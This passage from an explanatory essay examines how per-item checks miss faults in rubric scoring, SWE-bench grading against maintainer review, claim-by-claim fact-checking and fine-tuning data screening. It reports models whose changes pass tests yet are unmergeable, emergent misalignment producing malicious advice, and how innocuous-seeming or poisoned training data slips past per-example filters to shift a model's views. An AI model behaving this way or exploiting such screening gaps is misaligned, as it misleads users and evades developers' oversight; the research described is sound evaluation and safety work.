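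This doesn't explain why writing improved, since the writing rubrics also gave high rewards for correct material that nobody had requested. The researchers considered whether writing models work extra material into the text while medical models add it at the end, but its position hardly affected the reward. The comparison is also limited because science questions had 7.5 criteria on average and the other domains had 27 to 32, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the number of criteria.

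Some tasks require covering as many points as possible. On ResearchQA, which asks for surveys of scientific literature, the model trained with the plain sum scored 62.9 and the one trained with ProRubric scored 61.1, because the ProRubric model sometimes left out minor methods that a complete survey should include. An extra item does little harm to the reader of a survey, but with extra points in a medical answer, a parent with a feverish baby may have to read two thousand words to find out whether to go to hospital.

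## Code that passes every test but would not be accepted

In the medical rubrics, an answer could miss a vital point and make up for it elsewhere. Software tests usually don't allow this, because a change to a program has to pass all of them. But a project's maintainers may still not want a change that passes.

In an open-source project, someone reports a problem, called an issue, and a contributor submits a change to the code to fix it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change and either merges it into the project or asks for improvements.

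SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such issues from Python projects, which developers use to test AI coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading:

1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to find out whether the agent solved the problem.
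4. The program also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to find out whether the agent broke anything else.
5. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

One issue, for example, reports that a function in a mathematics library crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test runs the function on that input and checks the result.

A maintainer also cares whether a change works and doesn't break the rest of the code, but has no fixed list of things to check. A change that works may still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or make later changes difficult. The maintainer weighs all this together and makes a single decision about whether to accept the change.

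### How often maintainers disagreed with the tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how far the two kinds of verdict differ. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew some changes were human-written, but not which ones.

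After an adjustment for maintainers' inconsistency, the share of attempts they accepted averaged 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

It also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length.

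The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. So some changes were refused for problems the tests were supposed to catch. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were purely about quality. GPT-5's code was clearly worse in quality than the Claude models' code.

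METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the tests in 38% of runs. Staff then manually reviewed 15 of its changes and found that none could be merged as it stood. The table shows how many of those changes had each fault.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
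|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or type labels | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four passing changes are too few for precise percentages, but faults outside the main function were about as common whether or not the tests passed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change acceptable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work.

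A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that maintainers notice problems that separate checks couldn't find. Suppose a change must meet five independent requirements and has an 80% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all five is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, yet five separate checks would catch every failure.

### Adjusting for inconsistent maintainers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, although their own projects had merged them all. A single overall verdict can evidently be quite unreliable. On average, the maintainers rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

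METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

Before the adjustment the average gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together reveal the averages behind them. Let T be the percentage of attempts that pass the tests and M the percentage that maintainers accept. Then

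- T − M = 34.9,
- T − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting gives M/0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and T about 57.6. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39.4% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing 39.4 by 68 gives 58%, so even after the adjustment, maintainers would refuse about 42% of the AI changes that passed.

The division is right only if maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. But maintainers do accept bad changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. If METR's maintainers accepted 10% of bad changes, the share q of passing changes that are truly acceptable would satisfy 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.394. That would make q about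 51% instead of 58%, and the gap would grow from 24 to about 28 points.

The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 55% and 81%, and the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's stated margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The gap appeared in all three projects, but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so that difference may come from the reviewer rather than the project.

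Some of the study's conditions put the models at a disadvantage. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that projects run on every proposed change. But the study was lenient in asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing changes had in the earlier study. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

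### Tests that reject good work

The comparison counts every change that fails the tests as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 of the benchmark's problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution in 35.5% of the audited problems, and checked for things missing from the description in 18.8%.

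One of these problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent fails the tests if it fixes the problem correctly but chooses another name.

OpenAI had picked problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, so the audit was likely to find more flaws than an audit of a random sample would. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. METR had its maintainers look at a few changes that failed the tests, and they found good work on only 1 of 27 issues, though this sample wasn't random either.

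Overly strict tests could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. About 42 of every hundred attempts failed the tests, and 24 of those would have to be acceptable for the gap to close. Strict tests also can't explain why maintainers rejected changes that passed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Adding tests helps catch incomplete fixes, but each new test that requires a specific detail may reject a good solution that handles the detail differently.

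### Which refusals a separate check could have caught

Many of the faults that maintainers object to get through because a check is missing. Projects routinely use a program to check formatting. When a change breaks other code and no test fails, it is usually because nobody wrote a test for that code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a SWE-bench issue from Django, a framework for building websites, about a function that makes special characters safe to display. The fix also requires a change to a second function, which processes web addresses. The tests never run the second function, so a fix that changes only the first one passes.

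*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned reviewers' demands into separate tests, such as a test that an error message names the type of data that caused the error. It includes 303 repair tasks, each with an ordinary test of the fix and an extra test of one such demand. AI agents produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of these (34%) failed the extra one, even though the instructions had stated the demand. The share was 30% for GPT-5.5, and it rose to 45% when the instructions left the demand out.

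Separate checks can therefore catch a good deal of what ordinary tests miss. But the researchers kept only demands they could turn into a test, so we can't tell from their result what share of all rejections such tests would cover.

Sometimes the maintainers miss the fault too. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue about duplicate database results. A contributor fixed it with a command called `distinct()`, the change passed every test, and the project accepted it. Developers later found that the fix didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and removed it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years before the project adopted a different solution. When the researchers gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests. Running the tests on PostgreSQL could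 have exposed the fault, so this too looks like a missing check.

Yu and colleagues also collected 1,787 design requirements from past code reviews and had three LLM judges vote on whether AI-written changes met them. Fewer than half of the changes that passed the tests met all the applicable requirements. Passing the tests had almost no statistical association with meeting the requirements. The judges agreed with human experts in about 81% of cases.

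### How a change fits the project

Other objections depend on the rest of the project. A new function that sorts dates may be useful in one project and a duplicate in another that already has one. As with the spa's clients and treatments, a reviewer has to look at both the function and the project to tell which it is.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the good and bad versions behave identically. The task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output can distinguish this version from the one the maintainer wanted. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings to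 a file, it will save only the first line of each.

A check that reads the code can find this fault, and FrontierCode includes one. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and it tries to break down maintainers' judgement into explicit criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and every other change is scored by a weighted sum of the criteria. Good style therefore can't make up for a serious fault, as it could under the summed medical rubrics.

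Some of FrontierCode's criteria are ordinary tests, and others limit how much of the project a change may touch. Another checks that the agent's own tests fail on the unfixed code. This check would be useful on real projects too, because for 17 of 28 merged fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, the accompanying tests passed even without the fix. FrontierCode also uses an LLM to adapt its tests to the names a solution uses, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

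Maintainers can write down much of what they look for, but it takes a lot of work. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for FrontierCode, and each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote. The criteria for each task apply only to that task. For readability and conventions, FrontierCode still has an LLM read the change and score it, so some of the criteria are small holistic judgements.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Many of the criteria test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. These scores aren't acceptance rates, because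 a change that meets every essential criterion can still lose points for style.

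## Misleading stories made of true sentences

Code can be tested by running it, but a biography or a news summary can't, so fact-checkers break the text into separate claims, look each one up and report how many are true. That count doesn't reflect how the claims relate to one another.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, describe a widely used version of this method:

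1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each fact, a program retrieves relevant passages from a trusted source such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether the fact is true.
4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

Splitting text into individual facts helps because a sentence can be partly right. In biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a mixed sentence would be too harsh or too lenient. Human checkers found that 58.3% of the facts were supported, and the best automatic checker's estimate for these biographies was within half a percentage point of that.

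The method weights all facts equally and judges each one alone. Min and colleagues warn that it may not suit writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception". Their example of an omission is a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on accuracy. It mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen.

### Two men in one biography

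A text can score 100% on a claim-by-claim fact check and still describe a person who never existed. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had the model Llama-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley from Wikipedia passages. The biography described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but it had combined two men of that name. The birth date is that of a swimmer, and the death date is that of a man from American football. Wikipedia supports both dates, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the error.

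Their remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models, all for names that several people share.

| Model | Each fact alone | Facts grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
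| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Grouping reversed the ranking of the last two models. Llama copied its sources more faithfully than Tulu but was worse at telling people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, although it put Llama's gap at 8.9 points, compared with their 16.4.

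The fault went undetected largely because nobody had tested whether the facts belonged to the same person, and adding that test exposed much of it. But Chiang and Lee point out that facts can be wrongly joined in other ways. "Because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million" connects two true facts with a false causal link. They left such errors for later work.

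### The same events in a different order

A false "because" is at least visible on the page. A text can also suggest a false cause without any word for it, as in an example from Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*:

- True story: Mike hit Amy. Amy and Mike separated. Amy went to the movies with John.
- Misleading story: Amy went to the movies with John. Mike hit Amy. Amy and Mike separated.

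In the true story, Amy and a violent partner split up, and she later goes out with John. In the misleading one, her evening with John seems to provoke the violence, which shifts some of the blame to her. Both stories contain the same three sentences, so a checker that judges each sentence alone must give the same verdicts for both, and no way of combining those verdicts can distinguish the stories.

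True sentences can mislead because readers infer things the sentences don't state. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but misleading.

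Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, listed the events of each summary in chronological order. A program shuffled the list, and the model rebuilt the story one event at a time, treating each new event as later than the ones before it. Every summary got four misleading versions, whose difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. With n events, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

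share of inverted pairs = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Mike and Amy's story has three events, which form three pairs. The misleading version correctly puts the violence before the breakup, but wrongly puts the movies before both. It therefore inverts two of the three pairs, or about 0.67.

The share of inverted pairs is 0.80 to 0.90 at the easy level, 0.55 to 0.65 at medium, 0.30 to 0.40 at hard and 0.05 to 0.15 at extreme. Stories with fewer inverted pairs are harder to catch because they are closer to the truth. The researchers also had the model retell the stories with devices such as flashbacks. A true story told in flashback is still true, so a checker has to work out when the text implies each event happened, not just compare the order of the sentences.

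Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, reviewed 200 misleading versions. At every level, they judged that at least 96% changed the meaning, 98% kept the events intact and 94% read smoothly. They weren't asked whether the new order changed who seemed to be at fault, so some of these "lies" may be much less serious than the one about Amy.

### How well the checkers did

The table gives each method's AUC, in percent. All the methods except AlignScore used GPT-4o-mini.

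| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim (FActScore) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Sentence by sentence (AlignScore) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Events and their order (DoveScore) | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

Claim-by-claim checking did no better than guessing, as the Mike and Amy example would lead us to expect. Judging the whole text helped, but the judge still ranked a true summary above a misleading one slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The other whole-text judges ranged from small open models, which performed at chance, to models many times larger, and none had a higher average.

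Even the whole-text result may partly reflect wording. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, reached 53.96%. AlignScore did about equally well at every difficulty level, which suggests that it wasn't detecting order either. A language model wrote all the misleading versions, while people wrote the original summaries, so some of the misleading versions may have been recognizable by their style. But the whole-text judge's score falls as the reordering becomes subtler, so it was probably detecting order to some extent.

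On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate what a whole-text judge can do. The judge gave each text a score from 1 to 5, which produces many ties, and a tie counts as half right in the AUC. More importantly, its instructions were to look for factual errors that the source didn't support, with no mention of the order of events. It had the whole text, but its task was close to that of a claim-by-claim checker.

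### Making order one of the checks

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the separate claims but adds a check on how they relate:

1. A language model splits the text into events, which happen at some point in time, and descriptions, which don't depend on time.
2. It checks each event and description against the source.
3. It sorts the supported events twice, once into the order given by the source and once into the order implied by the text.
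4. A formula combines the results.

Let E be the share of events that the source supports, D the share of descriptions that it supports, and O the order score, which is 1 minus the share of inverted pairs. If a is the share of all facts that are events, then

DoveScore = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D.

Suppose the misleading story also mentions that Amy is beautiful, and the source agrees. The text has three events and one description, all supported, so a = 3/4 and E and D are 1. Two of the three pairs of events are in reverse order, so O is 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.5, whereas claim-by-claim checking would give 1.

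On MontageLie, DoveScore beat AlignScore, the best of the earlier fine-grained methods, by 8.6 percentage points. It beat claim-by-claim checking with the same model by 14.8 points, which is good evidence that claim-by-claim checking failed because it missed the order of events. But DoveScore's average was only one point above the whole-text judge's, and it did slightly worse at the extreme level. A fairer test of whether naming the relation helps would involve telling the whole-text judge to compare the order of events too, but Zheng and colleagues didn't report one.

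The formula helps explain the trouble at the extreme level. A story with ten events has 45 pairs. If the only inverted pair is the one that shifts the blame, the order score is still 44/45, or about 0.98. A few sorting mistakes on a true story could easily lower the score more than that. As with the summed medical rubrics, a single serious fault can have little effect on a score that combines many small successes.

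### What newer studies add

Models have improved since GPT-4o-mini. *LongNovel*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether models can find errors in summaries of long novels, including errors about time and cause. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 when it judged each summary as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.50. The 0.83 score covers eight kinds of error, many of them visible in a single claim, so it doesn't show how well the model detects a false order of events.

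The same benchmark compared judging the whole text with splitting the summary into short pieces and requiring every piece to pass. On the longest texts, splitting reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.50 but barely changed GPT-5.2's, from 0.74 to 0.75. The researchers suggest that the weaker model makes more mistakes on individual pieces, and that these accumulate as the number of pieces grows.

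More direct evidence for naming the relation to be checked comes from medicine. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) evaluates 52 AI-written histories of psychiatric patients. In these histories, it matters whether a symptom began before or after a treatment. A check of the individual claims found only five distorted ones and gave every history the top rating. A separate check of timing found 257 misplaced events, about 4% of all events. Neither check covers omissions, and the histories left out about half of the medical concepts in the records.

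In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that models often accept conclusions that a set of true posts doesn't establish, even after reviewing all the posts. Warning the models when no post directly supported the conclusion improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, the models that got the warning could also answer "uncertain", which may account for part of the gain.

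Models sometimes recognise a problem when asked about it directly but don't use that knowledge in their answers. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave models true statements that didn't apply to the question. The models often chose the wrong answer that the statement suggested, even when they had separately judged the statement to be out of scope. This is a reason to check separately whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and to record the verdict.

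But a check on relations can also reject good work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge whether answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. With no checklist, the model passed 80.6% of the texts that human annotators considered faithful and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. When a text had to pass ten separate checks, the model caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones.

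The check against inferences and causal links that go beyond what the source directly supports was among those that most often failed faithful answers. It failed 21 or 22 of 40, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, and the annotators had accepted that. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts.

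DoveScore's check is much narrower. It compares only the order of events in a text with their order in the source, and it doesn't penalise the text just for drawing a conclusion. These studies suggest that specifying which relation to check helps when that relation can be clearly determined from the source, and that a general ban on unsupported connections causes many false alarms.

### Claims that the text never states

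Some newer fact-checking methods try to keep causal and temporal relations when they split a text into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model lists these relations in a sentence before dividing it. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also restores them where the text omits them. If a model turned the misleading story into the claim "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John", an ordinary fact-checker could find that claim false.

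A part-by-part checker can catch events presented in the wrong order if it treats each pair of events as one part. Comparing every pair establishes the whole order, and a story with 50 events has only 1,225 pairs. Implied causes and motives are harder to check because no fixed list covers everything a reader might infer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees that splitting a claim into atomic parts preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved the truth could lose what the original wording implied.

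Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim, and that a fact-checker verify those too. The claim's score would be the share of these conclusions that are true. They haven't tested the idea. Scoring by share also has the same weakness as DoveScore's order score. If nine harmless implications of a story are true and the tenth, that Amy is to blame, is false, the story still scores 90%.

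## Acceptable training examples that together change a model's character

Training examples that are each acceptable can together teach a model a trait that nobody meant it to learn, just as true sentences can make up a misleading story.

Developers usually screen fine-tuning data one example at a time. An example is typically a question and the answer the model should learn to give. Either a moderation program flags pairs that contain, say, hate speech or instructions for a crime, or an LLM judge gives each pair a safety score. The developer drops the examples that fail and trains on the rest. This procedure doesn't compare the remaining examples with one another.

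### Learning what the examples share

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers in the examples more likely. Suppose the adjustment from each example has two parts. One part, of size 1, reflects what is specific to the example, such as facts about a particular tax. The other, of size 0.1, reflects what all the examples share, such as a preference for free markets. After 200 examples, the shared parts add up to 200 × 0.1 = 20, because they point in the same direction. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to only about √200 ≈ 14, less than the shared preference. Real training is more complicated, because each adjustment depends on the ones before it, but a weak shared element can build up in this way.

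The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code had no such effect.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a survey failed to predict this result. It also reports that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only if training penalises it for changing in other ways. Without the penalty, the model becomes bad in general, which fits the training data better and is more stable than learning the narrow behaviour alone.

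In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the words in bad medical advice that make models trained on it misaligned. In a Llama model, they found the effect concentrated in expressions of unwarranted certainty, while medical vocabulary contributed less than its share. They then trained new models that did not learn from the most influential words. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while excluding the same number of random words changed nothing. At least in Llama, then, the tone that the examples shared mattered more than their medical content.

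### Two hundred answers about economics

A careful reviewer could find the fault in a single example of insecure code or bad medical advice. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether examples without such faults can also change a model broadly. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one in dry academic prose from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced one sets out the trade-offs.

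The researchers reviewed every answer to make sure it was factually defensible and stuck to economics. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, separately on each set.

They call the spread of a lean to other topics ideological generalisation. To measure its breadth, they asked the models about subjects far from economics, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a question p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

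Δₖ(p) = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model.

A category of questions shows generalisation if its average shift differs significantly from zero. Negative numbers in the table are shifts to the right.

| Category | Right-leaning data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
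| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten categories | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

All ten categories moved significantly in the expected direction for both the left-leaning and right-leaning datasets. The small change on hobbies suggests that the judge wasn't just reacting to a new writing style. In a test without a judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original, so a developer checking only the model's abilities would have missed the change.

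The balanced data also moved the model slightly to the right. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so answers in the middle are to the right of what it would otherwise have written.

### Music, workplace advice and food safety

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 questions about musical taste. One set of answers expressed a preference for country music and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop, and neither mentioned politics. Training on the country set moved the model about 0.22 to the right on average over the same ten categories, and training on the other set moved it about 0.15 to the left. The researchers also gave the models a German government questionnaire that matches voters to parties. The original model's answers most closely matched the Greens. After training on the country set, the model's answers most closely matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in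 the German parliament.

Other datasets resembled what a company might use. Fifty answers to questions about workplace policy, written from a perspective that stresses diversity and inclusion, moved the model to the left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers had. A set of 62 practical answers about business and finance had a right-leaning and a left-leaning version, and each moved the model roughly three quarters as far as the economics answers with the same leaning.

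For the food-safety data, Claude answered 100 questions in a scientific style, in the style of a wellness magazine, or with pseudoscience. The researchers then tested a different kind of trait, whether the trained models pushed back on users who held dangerous delusions or planned to harm themselves, for example by stopping a necessary treatment. On a scale where 1 means the model firmly pushed back, the original model scored 0.74. Training on the wellness answers lowered this to 0.58, even though they gave the same accurate advice as the scientific ones. Training on pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10, but a reviewer would have had good reason to reject those examples.

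The wellness style also made the model's answers about hobbies 0.27 more credulous on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of what spread may have been a writing style more than beliefs.

### Extreme answers

Two further sets of 85 questions invited extreme answers, right-wing in one set and left-wing in the other. A judge scored the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). The worst replies endorsed racist pseudoscience or defended political violence. Models could produce such content even when a prompt looked harmless, and Graham and colleagues report in a conference poster that one model did so 28% of the time.

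| Training data | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Preference for pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Accurate food advice, scientific style | 0.15 | 0.15 |
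| Accurate food advice, wellness style | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| False food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

These scores support the ideological explanation less clearly than the breadth results do. The balanced economics data raised extremity on the right-wing questions as much as the right-leaning data did, so part of the rise must come from something other than the data's political lean. The right-leaning data also had a slightly larger effect on the left-wing questions than on the right-wing ones. The training may have taught the model to answer any question in the same detached academic way, including questions it used to challenge.

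Repeating the right-wing test with five replies per question separated the two datasets better. The original model scored 0.14, the model trained on balanced data 0.29 and the one trained on right-leaning data 0.40. So the lean matters, but more than half of the rise also occurred with balanced data.

### Training compared with prompting

A developer can also show a model examples without training it, by putting them in the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training questions with their answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They define amplification as the gap between the two shifts:

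amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting.

On new economics questions, putting examples in the prompt reproduced most of the effect of training. On other topics, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by about +0.15 on average, compared with +0.20 after training. Right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, compared with −0.20 after training. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved it slightly to the left.

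The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompted model was given five examples while the fine-tuned one was trained on 200 examples, four times each. Some of the amplification could come from the larger number of examples.

Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The left-leaning economics data moved it by +0.09 and the right-leaning data by −0.04, the same directions as before but smaller effects. The balanced data moved it by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning data did. When Gemma had to choose between two answers, the effects of the three datasets were in the expected order. The replication supports the finding that narrow data shifts views on other topics, but it is weak evidence about how the size of the shift depends on the data's political lean.

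All of these models answer without reasoning first, unlike the leading models of late 2026. The cause is also uncertain. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what sort of person would give the answers in its training examples, then answers other questions as that person would. Researchers have found internal features linked to such personas in models with emergent misalignment.

### What a single answer can reveal

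The lean of an economics answer is visible. An economist can tell which school the answer about taxes comes from, and a developer could have a judge label the lean of every answer and count the labels. To that extent, the moderation screening just lacked this check.

But the developer couldn't tell from the labels how far the lean would spread. The right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by −0.20 on average. When the researchers rewrote them in a conversational tone with the same claims, the shift was −0.13. When they kept the original answers but mixed in 200 ordinary ones on topics such as programming, it was −0.02, with a significant change in only two of the ten categories. The same mixing only halved the effect of the left-leaning answers, to +0.10. A reviewer can't predict the shift from reading one of the original answers, because the shift also depends on the model and the rest of the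 data.

Banning every answer that leans to one side would cause many false alarms, because it would exclude positions that respectable economists hold, even from mixed datasets where they do little harm. It would also let through the balanced answers, which moved both models to the right.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean, contrasting data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so the same examples can be harmless in one training set and harmful in another. A filter that judges each example without considering the rest of the set must therefore be wrong about one of those two sets.

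### Scoring examples by their effect

The screening described so far judges each example by its text. A developer could instead estimate how training on each example would change the model, while still checking examples one at a time. If this works, the failures above show only that developers have been using the wrong check for individual examples.

The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of an answer, g, gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. If training on example x moves the weights a small step of size η along g(x), the log-probability of some unsafe answer u changes by about

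η × g(x) · g(u),

where the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. An example is therefore suspect if its gradient resembles those of unsafe answers, however harmless its text.

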